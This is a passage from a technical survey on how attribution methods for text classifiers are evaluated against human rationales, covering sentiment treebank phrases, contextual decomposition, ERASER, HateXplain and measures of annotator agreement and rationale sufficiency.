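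The ratings describe how a phrase sounds to a reader, which is not always what the reviewer meant. Socher and colleagues cite the excerpt "ultimately feels empty and unsatisfying", which the website counted as favourable because the full review gave the film three stars out of five.

Token F1 and average precision need a set of marked words, so an analyst has to flatten the tree to use them. The analyst could mark each word whose own rating matches the sentence's label. For "not bad at all" and a positive label, this would probably mark nothing, since "bad" is negative and the other words are neutral. Alternatively, the analyst could mark every word in the longest phrase with a matching rating. This would mark all four words, including "at", so an explanation that ranked "at" first would get a hit.

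Either way, the flattened reference no longer shows how strong the ratings were or which words reversed the sentiment of others. Socher and colleagues discuss the sentence "This film doesn't care about cleverness, wit or any other kind of intelligent humor". The words from "care" onwards form a positive phrase, which "doesn't" makes negative. Marking the whole negative phrase makes "cleverness" count as a reason for a negative verdict, just as "doesn't" does.

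### One word, several defensible scores

A hypothetical model shows why "bad" is hard to score. It outputs 0 for an empty text, −0.5 for "not at all", −2 for "bad at all" and +1 for "not bad at all". The words "at all" have no effect of their own.

| Question | Score of "bad" | Score of "not" |
|---|---|---|
| What does the word add to an empty text? | −2 | −0.5 |
| How far does the output fall without it (occlusion)? | 1.5 | 3 |
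| What is the average of the two (Shapley value)? | −0.25 | 1.25 |

All three scores for "bad" are correct, but they measure different things. A lexicon matches the negative scores, and a flattened treebank that marks the whole phrase matches the positive one. An attribution method that gives "bad" a negative score may therefore be describing the model correctly, even though "bad" is part of the phrase that makes the review favourable.

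*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) describes the reverse of this case. Occlusion gives "interesting" a negative score in "not interesting", because the text becomes less negative when the word is removed. No score for a single word shows that "not" reversed the meaning of its neighbour. The analyst has to score the whole phrase and subtract the scores of its parts to see that. In the invented model, the phrase scores 1 and its parts score −0.5 and −2, so the combination adds 3.5.

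### Methods that score phrases

Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch and colleagues designed for LSTMs, can score any phrase in the input. It splits each internal vector $h$ into two parts, $h = \beta + \gamma$, where $\beta$ comes from the phrase alone and $\gamma$ is everything else, including interactions between the phrase and other words. The phrase's score is the contribution of $\beta$ to the output.

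The split is easy for additions but not for curved functions such as tanh, because the tanh of a sum is not the sum of the tanhs. Contextual decomposition averages over the orders in which the parts could have been added. With two parts, $y_1$ is credited with

$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\bigr]$$

which is the same calculation as for the Shapley values in the table above. Where the LSTM multiplies two values, the method expands the product and credits the phrase only with terms that involve no outside words.

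In "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. The other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. To test this more widely, Murdoch and colleagues searched the treebank for reviews containing a phrase that is one third to two thirds as long as the review and has the opposite rating. One such review begins with praise for an actress and continues with "but it gets harder and harder to understand her choices". They measured how well each method separated the positive phrases from the negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. For methods that score only individual words, they added up the scores of the words in each phrase.

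| Method | Correlation with word weights, film reviews | Correlation with word weights, Yelp | Separation of treebank phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Occlusion | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition (an earlier method for LSTMs) | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Gradient×input | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.61 |

On film reviews, integrated gradients is almost as good as contextual decomposition when the reference is a list of words, but much worse when it is a set of phrases. Gradient×input ranks last on the word list and second on the phrases.

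Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases, all of which come from negative reviews. Murdoch and colleagues count this as a failure, although the model may give little weight to praise followed by "but", or even use it as evidence that criticism is coming, and then a negative score would be accurate. The treebank labels can't show whether the model does this, because the raters never saw the phrases in their sentences. Comparison with these labels favours methods that filter out context, as contextual decomposition was built to do.

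The results on negation are more convincing because they concern the combination itself. For each negated phrase in the treebank, Murdoch and colleagues subtracted the scores of the parts from the score of the whole, as in the invented example. The differences for phrases like "isn't a bad film" were clearly separate from those for phrases like "isn't very interesting". With occlusion, the two groups overlapped around zero. The LSTM also represented "not bad" and "never dull" similarly, judging by the $\beta$ vectors.

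*Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) extended the method to other types of network and automated the choice of phrases. Agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) starts with the highest-scoring words and builds a tree of phrases by repeatedly adding a neighbouring word, giving priority to additions that raise the score most. For "not very good", it shows "very good" as strongly positive and the full phrase as negative. In another example, an LSTM wrongly classified a review as positive. The LSTM had scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a longer passage about the film's failure to rise above the ordinary as negative, and it made the error only when combining the two. HEDGE, which *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes alongside ACD, builds its tree from the top down.

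Jin and colleagues object that the scores from both decomposition methods still depend on the rest of the sentence, because the formula for $\beta$ includes values from outside the phrase. They propose to average over many contexts instead:

$$\phi(p) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\bigl[s(\hat{x}) - s(\hat{x} \setminus p)\bigr]$$

Here $s$ is the model's output, $\hat{x}$ is the sentence with new words around the phrase $p$, and $\hat{x} \setminus p$ is the same text with $p$ masked. The sampling and occlusion algorithm (SOC) uses a small language model to supply 20 alternatives for the ten words around the phrase. A related algorithm, SCD, applies the same averaging inside contextual decomposition. The table shows the correlation between phrase scores and treebank ratings. Neither model was trained on the phrase ratings.

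| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| SCD | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| GradSHAP (additive word scores) | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| The model's output for the phrase alone | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Occlusion | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| ACD | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.31 | 0.47 |

GradSHAP, which cannot represent negation, beats both older decomposition methods on both models, even though contextual decomposition was made for LSTMs. Most phrases probably contain no reversal, so a correlation over all of them is a weak test of how well a method handles reversals. For the LSTM, running the model on the phrase alone scores within 0.01 of the best result, and this procedure is also the closest to what the raters did. High correlations in this test therefore show that the model judges isolated phrases much as people do. They are weaker evidence about what a phrase contributed to one review,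 and Jin and colleagues accept that averaging over contexts describes a model's general behaviour.

### Mixed documents

Poerner and colleagues avoided word and phrase ratings altogether. They split test documents into sentences, shuffled them and joined ten at a time into new documents. Each sentence keeps the label of the document it came from. If a classifier calls the mixture positive, the highest-scoring word should come from a sentence that was originally part of a positive review:

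$$\mathrm{hit} = \mathbf{1}\bigl[\,y(w_{\max}) = f(X)\,\bigr]$$

Here $f(X)$ is the label the classifier gave to the mixture, $w_{\max}$ is the highest-scoring word for that label, and $y$ is the label of that word's original document. If "not bad at all" comes from a favourable review, any of its words counts as a hit when the classifier labels the mixture favourable. The test therefore accepts an explanation that gives "not" a high score and "bad" a negative one, an explanation that gives both words high scores, and an explanation that scores "at" highest.

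The test used Yelp reviews, with two labels, and newsgroup posts about 20 topics. It covered five networks trained for each collection, four of them recurrent or partly recurrent and one convolutional. It excluded mixed documents whose predicted label matched none of their sentences. The comparison used up to 150 ordinary newsgroup posts on medicine and electronics in which a person had marked the relevant words. The table gives the lowest and highest hit rates across the five networks.

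| Method | Mixed Yelp reviews | Mixed newsgroup posts | Human-marked posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 0.91–0.94 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.76–0.85 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.85–0.94 | 0.78–0.89 | 0.70–0.84 |
| LRP | 0.84–0.92 | 0.79–0.89 | 0.72–0.85 |
| Integrated gradients (×input) | 0.84–0.90 | 0.60–0.89 | 0.21–0.82 |
| Gradient×input | 0.77–0.88 | 0.59–0.89 | 0.14–0.80 |
| Occlusion, one word at a time | 0.61–0.84 | 0.60–0.82 | 0.10–0.77 |
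| Gradient norm | 0.61–0.70 | 0.25–0.79 | 0.07–0.74 |
| Random word | 0.66–0.70 | 0.19–0.22 | 0.06–0.09 |

A randomly chosen word is a hit about 70% of the time on Yelp, because with only two labels a classifier usually chooses the one that most of the sentences have. This is the main reason the Yelp figures look better than the newsgroup figures. On one of the recurrent networks, LIMSSE scored 0.94 on Yelp, where chance was 0.69, and 0.85 on newsgroups, where chance was 0.20. Both scores are about 81% of the way from chance to a perfect result.

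The gradient norm is no better than chance on Yelp. Poerner and colleagues think this is because the norm cannot distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it. In a mixed document that the classifier labels positive, the word with the largest effect may well be an insult from a negative review.

LIMSSE does better than the other methods on sentiment, although it did poorly on subject-verb agreement. The short pieces of text it uses can contain all of a phrase like "not bad at all", but they miss a subject that is far from its verb. A method's rank on sentiment is therefore a poor guide to its rank on grammar.

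With two labels, the result also depends on which output the analyst explains. For the convolutional network on Yelp, gradient×input found the right sentence in 86% of cases when applied to the raw score for the predicted label, and in 95% when applied to the probability. Poerner and colleagues suspect that the network stores part of its evidence for "positive" as evidence against "negative", which an explanation of the "positive" score alone will miss.

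A review's overall label describes its individual sentences only roughly. Favourable reviews contain complaints, and almost all reviews contain neutral sentences, so a method can get a hit by choosing a word that the classifier ignored. The LSTM results reflect this leniency, with gradient×input scoring 0.59 on mixed newsgroup posts but only 0.14 on the human-marked ones. Human marks can be too strict, because annotators may leave out words that the classifier uses. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a classifier probably learns it as a sign of that topic. LRP highlighted the name, but the annotator had not marked it. In a mixed document, "Kolstad" would count as a hit if it came from an electronics post.

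### A comparison on five properties

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared methods on more than agreement with people. They used e-SNLI, film reviews with passages marked by annotators, and tweets with the words that carry the sentiment marked. On each dataset they trained a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT, five times each with different random starting values. The methods were the plain gradient, gradient×input, guided backpropagation (a gradient variant that passes back only positive values), occlusion, Shapley sampling and LIME. They tested five properties:

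- **Agreement with people** is the average precision of the scores against the human marks.
- **Faithfulness** is measured by masking 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the words, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and calculating the area under the curve of the model's performance. A lower area is better.
- **Confidence indication** is how well the model's confidence can be predicted from the difference between the scores for the chosen label and those for the other labels.
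- **Rationale consistency** is whether two copies of a model that process a text similarly inside also get similar explanations.
- **Dataset consistency** is the same comparison for pairs of texts in one model.

The explanations were for the correct label, even when the model predicted a different one. The table shows BERT's results on the two sentiment datasets. The combined result is the mean of all five properties, each rescaled to between 0 and 1.

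| Method | Agreement, reviews | Agreement, tweets | Masking area, reviews | Masking area, tweets | Combined, reviews | Combined, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | 0.188 | 0.726 | 49.1 | 39.3 | 0.687 | 0.696 |
| Gradient×input, norm | 0.193 | 0.774 | 50.2 | 37.0 | 0.676 | 0.754 |
| Gradient×input, mean | 0.118 | 0.620 | 64.5 | 55.5 | 0.432 | 0.307 |
| LIME | 0.127 | 0.745 | 59.0 | 42.2 | 0.604 | 0.553 |
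| Shapley sampling | 0.168 | 0.716 | 65.8 | 53.0 | 0.481 | 0.667 |
| Occlusion | 0.091 | 0.710 | 69.0 | 52.2 | 0.323 | 0.556 |
| Random scores | 0.079 | 0.573 | 49.3 | 56.5 | 0.517 | 0.185 |

Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods are the best overall. A gradient method has the highest combined result in seven of the nine pairings of model and dataset, and LIME has the highest in the other two. Their conclusion holds only for some ways of combining the numbers in an embedding. Gradient×input is among the worst methods when the mean is used instead of the norm, much as Zaman and Belinkov later found on entailment. Shapley sampling, LIME and occlusion were better at indicating confidence, which they measure when they alter the input. They also require a lot of computation. For BERT on tweets, LIME took more than 500 times as much as the gradient.

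The evidence is much stronger for tweets than for film reviews. On reviews, masking the words that the gradient ranked highest reduced BERT's performance no more than masking words at random, and masking the words chosen by occlusion reduced it less than random masking did. Random scores also have a better combined result on reviews than Shapley sampling. This may be partly because the reviews are long. They average 835 tokens, while BERT accepts at most 512, so it probably never processed the end of many of them.

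Atanasova and colleagues also applied the methods to untrained networks. On film reviews, the agreement for the LSTM's gradient norms was 0.108 after training and 0.106 before it, compared with 0.079 for random scores. Almost none of the small agreement above chance therefore came from what the LSTM learned about sentiment. For BERT on tweets, however, training raised agreement from 0.498 to 0.726.

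They suggest that more accurate models agree better with people, and write that the two smaller networks always agree less than BERT. Their figures for tweets contradict this, since the plain gradient reached 0.816 on the convolutional network, which was less accurate than BERT, while no method exceeded 0.774 on BERT. They also found that methods with high agreement were not always highly faithful, and warn against using one measure to estimate the other. They nevertheless weight both equally in their combined result, so a method can rank higher by matching the annotators better without describing the model any better.

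### Later results

More recent work supports only part of this ranking. In Dhaini and colleagues' 2025 tests on film reviews, SHAP agreed best with people, whereas Atanasova and colleagues had found gradient×input slightly ahead of Shapley sampling. DeepLIFT scored highest on faithfulness in the same 2025 tests, which fits the earlier ranking better because DeepLIFT passes scores backwards through the network much as gradient methods do.

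Neither result is strong evidence about current language models. The BERT model of 2020 has 110 million parameters and a final layer that chooses between fixed labels. A current model normally gives its verdict in words, so the analyst has to explain why it wrote "positive" instead of "negative", and words in the prompt's instructions can get the highest scores instead of words in the review. In the agreement tests of Arras and colleagues, the gradient norm ranked first on a BERT model but fell below chance on a Llama 3 model, which is a reason for caution. Sentiment may behave differently, and mixed documents could be used to test this without new annotation. The test would have to force a choice between the two labels, since a capable model might reasonably reply that the opinions in such a text are mixed.

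## What human rationales record and how far annotators agree

Human rationales were first collected to train classifiers. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, wanted to train a sentiment classifier on fewer film reviews. A label marks a review of several hundred words as positive but does not show which words make it positive, so the researchers had an annotator highlight the phrases that supported each label. They called these phrases rationales.

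For every marked phrase, they made a copy of the review without it and required the classifier to be less certain about the copy:

$$y\,(w \cdot x - w \cdot v) \ge \mu$$

Here $w$ contains one weight per word, $x$ is the review, $v$ is the copy, $y$ is the label (+1 or −1) and $\mu$ is the required drop in certainty. The classifier could break this rule for a penalty. On the largest training set, the rationales raised its accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%.

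One of the three researchers marked 1,800 reviews, with an average of 8.6 phrases in each. The reviews were already labeled, so the task was to justify the labels. Annotators were told to mark the most important words and phrases for or against seeing the film. They were supposed to mark enough to be convincing but did not have to mark everything, and they could skim plot summaries.

### Enough evidence or all of it

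DeYoung and colleagues included these reviews in ERASER with six other collections for very different tasks. In MultiRC, annotators marked the sentences needed to answer a question about a passage, and in FEVER they marked the part of a Wikipedia text that supports or refutes a claim. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, CoS-E has multiple-choice questions that require common sense, and Evidence Inference has questions about whether a clinical trial found that a treatment had an effect. Texts average 16 tokens in e-SNLI, the seventh collection, and 4,761 in Evidence Inference.

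*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) compares four of these collections with two others, WikiAttack and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). WikiAttack contains comments by Wikipedia editors, some with personal attacks. The SST rationales come from a rule that selects each phrase with a stronger rating than any phrase inside it. The table gives average lengths in words. The share is not the ratio of these averages (for WikiAttack, it is 19.1% rather than 12.5%), probably because Carton and colleagues averaged the shares of individual texts.

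| Collection | Text length | Rationale length | Share marked | Unit | All evidence expected? | Share differs by label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | 51.8 | 6.5 | 19.1% | word | yes | yes |
| SST | 19.3 | 6.5 | 34.6% | word | yes | no |
| Film reviews | 774.3 | 82.4 | 11.3% | word | no | no |
| MultiRC | 321.7 | 69.8 | 22.9% | sentence | yes | no |
| FEVER | 320.7 | 53.6 | 24.0% | sentence | no | no |
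| e-SNLI | 21.3 | 5.0 | 25.2% | word | yes | yes |

The film reviews have the lowest share, as expected, since their guidelines tell annotators not to look for all the evidence. DeYoung and colleagues later hired people to mark all the evidence in some of the reviews. These annotators marked 19% of the text in 50 reviews, whereas the original rationales covered 7% of the text in 150 others. They chose more passages (about 12 per review instead of 8) and longer ones (13 tokens instead of 7). The two sets of rationales came from different people and different reviews, so the instruction may not explain the whole gap. Medical professionals did the same for the clinical trials, and the share of text marked rose from 1.4% to 4.5%.

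An attribution method can therefore lose points for finding a good reason in a review because the annotator had already marked enough evidence and stopped. Precision is less trustworthy than recall on such data, since some apparent errors are valid reasons that the annotator left unmarked.

Researchers disagree about which collections contain all the evidence. DeYoung and colleagues include FEVER, but Carton and colleagues do not. Both groups include e-SNLI, but *A Fine-grained Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Neural NLP* lists it as incomplete.

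The fine-grained benchmark defines three properties for a rationale. It is sufficient if people can reach the correct answer from the marked words alone, compact if removing any of these words would make the answer wrong or hard to reach, and comprehensive if the unmarked words no longer imply the answer. When a text gives several independent reasons for its label, a rationale that marks all of them is not compact, but one that marks only a single reason is not comprehensive, so the benchmark stores each reason as a separate set of words. English sentiment texts have 2.1 such sets on average and Chinese ones have 1.4.

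Language students marked the words and sorted them into sets, and senior annotators then rated their confidence that each property held. Rationales with low ratings went back to the students, and the benchmark's developers discarded any text that still failed after three rounds. This probably produces cleaner references than a single pass, but it also removes the texts whose reasons are hardest to identify. Because the students were also supposed to follow their intuitions about how a model decides, their marks are partly guesses about models, which makes them an odd standard for finding out what a model does.

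### Whole sentences and empty rationales

When annotators mark whole sentences, the reference includes many words that nobody would give as a reason. An explanation of a MultiRC answer gets credit for ranking "the" first if that "the" is in a marked sentence. Sentence-level references can therefore test whether a method finds the right part of a long text, but not whether it finds the right word.

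Marked evidence can also depend on a sentence that the annotator left unmarked. Carton and colleagues cite a FEVER claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator marked evidence for the date but not the album's title in the sentence before. Someone who has read the whole passage knows which album "It" refers to and may not think of the title as evidence. A model given only the marked words lacks that information.

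Some labels apply when evidence is absent. WikiAttack annotators were asked to highlight every personal attack, so the correct rationale for "no attack" is empty. On average, they marked 35% of the words in comments with attacks and less than 5% in comments without. The amount marked also varies by label in e-SNLI, because each label has its own rules. Annotators had to mark at least one word of the premise for an entailment and at least one word in each sentence for a contradiction, while for neutral pairs they were allowed to mark words only in the hypothesis. They marked nearly 40% of the words in entailments and 16% in neutral pairs.

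*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Three crowd workers classified each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If the majority chose "hateful" or "offensive", two or three people then highlighted the words or phrases that could justify the label; normal posts have no highlights. The annotators marked about 5.5 tokens per post, and posts in the whole collection average 23.4 tokens.

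An empty reference breaks the usual measures. Recall is undefined, and every word that an explanation selects is wrong. Researchers have dealt with this in several ways:

- Mathew and colleagues gave every word of a normal post the same weight when they trained models on the rationales.
- *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) leaves neutral tweets out of its main sentiment dataset because they have no rationales.
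- Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, leaves out normal posts and trains a small network to predict rationales from BERT's attention weights. The network always selects at least one word, on the assumption that every prediction has some supporting evidence.

That assumption is doubtful for a post that a reader calls normal because nothing in it is insulting. Leaving such posts out avoids the problem, but the results then apply only to labels that people can justify by pointing to words.

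### How much annotators agree

Zaidan and colleagues had four people mark rationales in the same film reviews. Two were paid students and two were researchers on the project. The table shows how many phrases each person marked per review, and how often another person marked at least part of the same phrase.

| Annotator | Phrases per review | Also marked by student 1 | Also marked by student 2 | Also marked by researcher 1 | Also marked by researcher 2 |
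|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 5.0 | – | 70% | 63% | 80% |
| Student 2 | 10.1 | 42% | – | 50% | 68% |
| Researcher 1 | 6.5 | 49% | 68% | – | 80% |
| Researcher 2 | 11.4 | 40% | 56% | 49% | – |

Much of the disagreement arises because some annotators mark more phrases than others. Researcher 2 marked more than twice as many phrases as student 1 and so included 80% of the student's phrases, while the student included only 40% of the researcher's. Of student 1's phrases, 91% overlapped with a phrase that at least one other person had marked, so an annotator who marks few phrases mostly picks ones that others also consider important. *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) presents a statistical model that learns a particular annotator's habits in choosing rationales.

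The four annotators agreed much better on the labels, with any two giving the same label to between 92% and 97% of the reviews. When they disagreed on a label, they sometimes marked the same words as evidence. For example, one marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason to call a review positive, and another marked part of the same passage as a reason to call it negative.

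Percentages like these are hard to compare between collections, because people who mark few words agree on most of the unmarked ones by default. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed rate of disagreement and $D_e$ is the rate expected if the same marks were distributed at random. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Suppose two people read "The plot is thin but the songs are absolutely delightful". One marks "absolutely delightful", and the other marks "songs" and "delightful". They disagree about two of the ten words, so $D_o$ is 0.2. Of their 20 judgements, 4 are marks, so two judgements drawn at random would differ with probability 0.34, which is $D_e$. Alpha is therefore $1 - 0.2/0.34$, or about 0.41, although the two people agree on 80% of the words.

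DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa and found values from 0.62 for BoolQ and CoS-E to 0.85 for FEVER, which they describe as substantial agreement or better. For several datasets, however, they compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own vote. If three people each marked a quarter of the words at random, each would still reach a kappa of about 0.43 with their majority vote. The 0.74 for e-SNLI, where three annotators marked roughly a quarter of the words, is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

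The film reviews in ERASER had only two annotators. On average, an annotator had marked 99% of the words in the majority version, but only 69% of the words an annotator marked were in it. This suggests that a word needed both annotators' votes to be included. If so, the two annotators' agreement with each other, measured as token F1, was about 0.69 rather than the reported 0.80. Agreement between annotators is a useful upper reference point for attribution methods, as random scores are a lower one. A method that agreed with one annotator at 0.69 would match that person about as well as the other annotator did.

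### Disagreement about hate speech

Judging whether a post is hateful is more subjective than judging whether a reviewer liked a film. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an alpha of 0.42 for the labels in HateXplain and 0.49 for the rationales. In HateBRXplain, a collection of Portuguese Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, alpha is 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the rationales. The difference in agreement may not come from the posts, because HateBRXplain used two experts who chose between two labels, while HateXplain used crowd workers and three labels. *X-MuTeST* (2026) adds word-level rationales for hate speech in English and in Hindi and Telugu, which previously had none.

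Part of the agreement on HateXplain may come from how Mathew and colleagues collected the posts. They searched for words common in abusive posts, so many of the posts contain an obvious word to highlight. The three content words highlighted most often in offensive posts appear in 47% of those posts. A program that looked up insults in a dictionary would probably match these rationales fairly well without access to the classifier.

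The labels that the rationales justify are also questionable. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a classifier that disagreed with the HateXplain label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed these cases and considered 335 of them problematic, such as posts labelled normal that insulted people for their identity. They reviewed only disagreements, so their findings don't give an error rate for the whole collection. If a label is wrong, its rationale supports the wrong answer, and an accurate explanation of a correct prediction should not match it.

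When several people mark a text differently, researchers have to merge their marks into one reference. Muscato and colleagues compare a majority vote, the union of all marks, and a soft version that weights each word by the share of people who marked it, so a word marked by two of three people gets a weight of two thirds. Suppose all three mark "delightful" and one of them also marks "songs". The majority vote drops "songs", the union gives both words equal weight, and the soft version gives "delightful" more weight.

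Muscato and colleagues trained classifiers to match their attention weights to the merged rationales and concluded that softer versions of the rationales generally give better results, but their figures only partly support this. With one training method, the best soft version gave a higher token F1 than the majority version on HateXplain (0.68 against 0.65) but a lower one on the Portuguese comments (0.66 against 0.75). Soft versions may help more where annotators disagree more, though a comparison of two datasets can't establish that.

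Merging can also hide differences between groups of annotators. Mihaila notes that annotators highlight different words, particularly across demographic groups. If two of three annotators share a background and the third recognises a coded insult that they miss, a majority vote removes the insult from the reference. With only two or three annotators per text, researchers also cannot distinguish group differences from individual ones. Mathew and colleagues selected 253 of 621 candidates after a trial round, based on how accurately they classified posts. This probably improved the data, but it may also have excluded people who read the posts differently from the researchers.

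### Rationales written by a language model

Mihaila reports an alpha of 0.84 for rationales on SST-2 (film review sentences with two labels), 0.64 on CoLA (sentences labeled as grammatically acceptable or not) and 0.46 on HateXplain. Mihaila's explanation is that words like "excellent" clearly signal sentiment, while grammatical errors are subtler and hate speech is subjective. This is plausible, but the three numbers do not measure the same thing.

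SST-2 and CoLA have no human rationales for individual words, so Mihaila had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write them. Two people then verified 195 of these rationales for SST-2 and 51 for CoLA, and the alphas measure their agreement. Both started from the same suggestions, so if each accepts most of the words the model marked, they will agree even if they would have chosen different words without the suggestions. Zaman and Belinkov's corrected highlights for entailment have the same weakness.

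In Mihaila's validation, the language model with the final prompt for SST-2 found 77% of the words in the reference, but only 58% of the words it marked were correct. For CoLA, the figures were 92% and 85%. The model therefore did better on grammar (CoLA), although the two people agreed more on sentiment (SST-2).

Mathew and colleagues report the 0.46 for HateXplain when describing how three people chose each post's class, so it probably measures agreement on labels. Muscato and colleagues' 0.49 is a better measure of agreement on rationales, but it comes from people who highlighted words themselves, so it still isn't comparable with the 0.84.

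Rationales from a language model are easy to obtain, and Mihaila used them for both training and testing. When they serve as the reference for attribution methods, however, the comparison tests whether a classifier uses the words that another model selected, rather than the words that people consider important. Having people check the rationales answers this objection only if the checkers are willing to reject a reasonable suggestion in favour of a better one.

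### Reading rationales off edits

Stevens and Su (2020), in *An Investigation of Language Model Interpretability via Sentence Editing*, took rationales from editors' changes, so nobody had to write them down afterwards. They object that in many datasets one person chose the label and another marked the reasons, so the marks may not show what the first person used. Their dataset contains sentences from scientific papers before and after professional editing. The task is to decide whether a sentence needs an edit, and the words the editor removed serve as the rationale.

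This only works for some edits. If an editor corrects the form of a verb, the old form looks wrong only next to its subject, so the removed word alone is not sufficient evidence. Stevens and Su therefore kept 1,321 spelling corrections, such as "descripted" changed to "described", and 6,741 edits that only delete text, such as cutting "must note that we" from "However, we must note that we still have no means of deciding".

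They call these rationales faithful because the removed text is the source of the problem. This is convincing for spelling errors, since the misspelled word alone shows that the sentence needs an edit. It is less clear for deletions. If an editor cuts the second "also" from "We also find that this also holds", part of the reason is the first "also", which stays in the text. The edit therefore doesn't always record all the evidence that led to it. The approach also requires a task in which people change the text, so it has no obvious equivalent for deciding whether a review is positive.

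### Justifications after the decision

Zaidan and colleagues assumed that readers find reasons while choosing a label, so marking phrases only makes those reasons explicit. As evidence, they point out that choosing a label and marking phrases together took less time than doing the two tasks separately. For three of the four annotators, the combined task took roughly twice as long as choosing a label alone.

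Another possible explanation for the timings is that someone who does both tasks at once reads the review only once, which saves time whether or not the marked phrases determined the label. The two students also marked phrases about as quickly when the label was supplied (0.40 and 0.54 minutes per kilobyte of text) as when they had to choose it themselves (0.40 and 0.51). They could evidently find reasons for someone else's label without much trouble.

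Annotators often know the label before they mark a rationale. The film reviews were already labeled when the main annotator began marking them, and the annotators of e-SNLI and the fine-grained benchmark also knew the answer. Mathew and colleagues tried to have the same people classify a post and then highlight it, but this was not always possible.

A rationale is therefore a justification, which may not match how the annotator reached the decision. An annotator might sense from the tone of the first paragraph that a reviewer is bored, then mark "tedious" in the third because it is easier to defend. Showing only the marked words to new readers would test whether those words are enough to reach the verdict ("sufficiency" in the fine-grained benchmark). But even if every new reader reached the same verdict, that would not show which words convinced the annotator. This hardly matters for training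 a classifier, because "tedious" is good evidence of a negative review whether or not the annotator relied on it.

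## Whether agreement with people shows that an explanation is faithful

When an attribution method agrees well with annotators, it is tempting to conclude that the method also shows correctly what the model relied on. The argument behind that conclusion has three premises:

1. Annotators mark the evidence that settles the label.
2. A model that predicts the right label uses the same evidence.
3. A faithful explanation shows the evidence that the model uses.

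If all three are true, a faithful explanation of a correct prediction must match the annotation, so a method that often fails to match it is often unfaithful.

### Testing the annotation on a model

To check whether the marked words settle a label, researchers can show a model only those words, and then everything except those words. DeYoung and colleagues built two measures for ERASER this way. A rationale is sufficient if the model keeps its prediction when it sees only the marked words, and comprehensive if the model loses its prediction without them. Carton and colleagues define both measures so that they run from 0 to 1 and higher is better:

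$$\mathrm{Suff}(\alpha) = 1 - \max\bigl(0,\; p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{\alpha})\bigr)$$

$$\mathrm{Comp}(\alpha) = \max\bigl(0,\; p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{1-\alpha})\bigr)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the label the model predicts from the full text $x$, $x_{\alpha}$ is the text reduced to the marked words, and $x_{1-\alpha}$ is the text without them. In ERASER itself, sufficiency is the plain difference between the two probabilities, so a lower value is better.

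Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for a full review, 0.70 for the marked words alone and 0.75 for the rest. Sufficiency is then 0.80 and comprehensiveness is 0.15. These values are hard to interpret without knowing what the classifier does with an empty text. If it gives "positive" 0.60 by default, the full review adds only 0.30, and the marked words alone add 0.10 of that. Carton and colleagues therefore rescale both measures:

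$$\mathrm{NormSuff} = \frac{\mathrm{Suff}(\alpha) - \mathrm{Suff}(0)}{1 - \mathrm{Suff}(0)}, \qquad \mathrm{NormComp} = \frac{\mathrm{Comp}(\alpha)}{\mathrm{Comp}(1)}$$

$\mathrm{Suff}(0)$ is the sufficiency of a rationale with no words, and $\mathrm{Comp}(1)$ is the comprehensiveness of one that contains the whole text. In the example, normalised sufficiency is 0.33 and normalised comprehensiveness is 0.50, so the marked words look much less sufficient than they did before normalisation.

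Carton and colleagues applied the measures to the human rationales in their six collections, using logistic regression, random forests, an LSTM and RoBERTa. RoBERTa was the most accurate, but in five of the six collections the rationales were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or a random forest. Comprehensiveness, however, was very low for the two simple models and between 0.3 and 0.5 for RoBERTa, so RoBERTa depended considerably on the marked words.

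Low sufficiency has at least three possible causes. The annotators may have left out something necessary, as with the album title missing from the FEVER rationale about *No Way Out*, where sufficiency was 0.005. The model may use other evidence, or it may perform poorly on a few isolated words, a kind of input it never saw in training. Simple classifiers that ignore word order would be less affected by such fragments, which could explain part of their lead.

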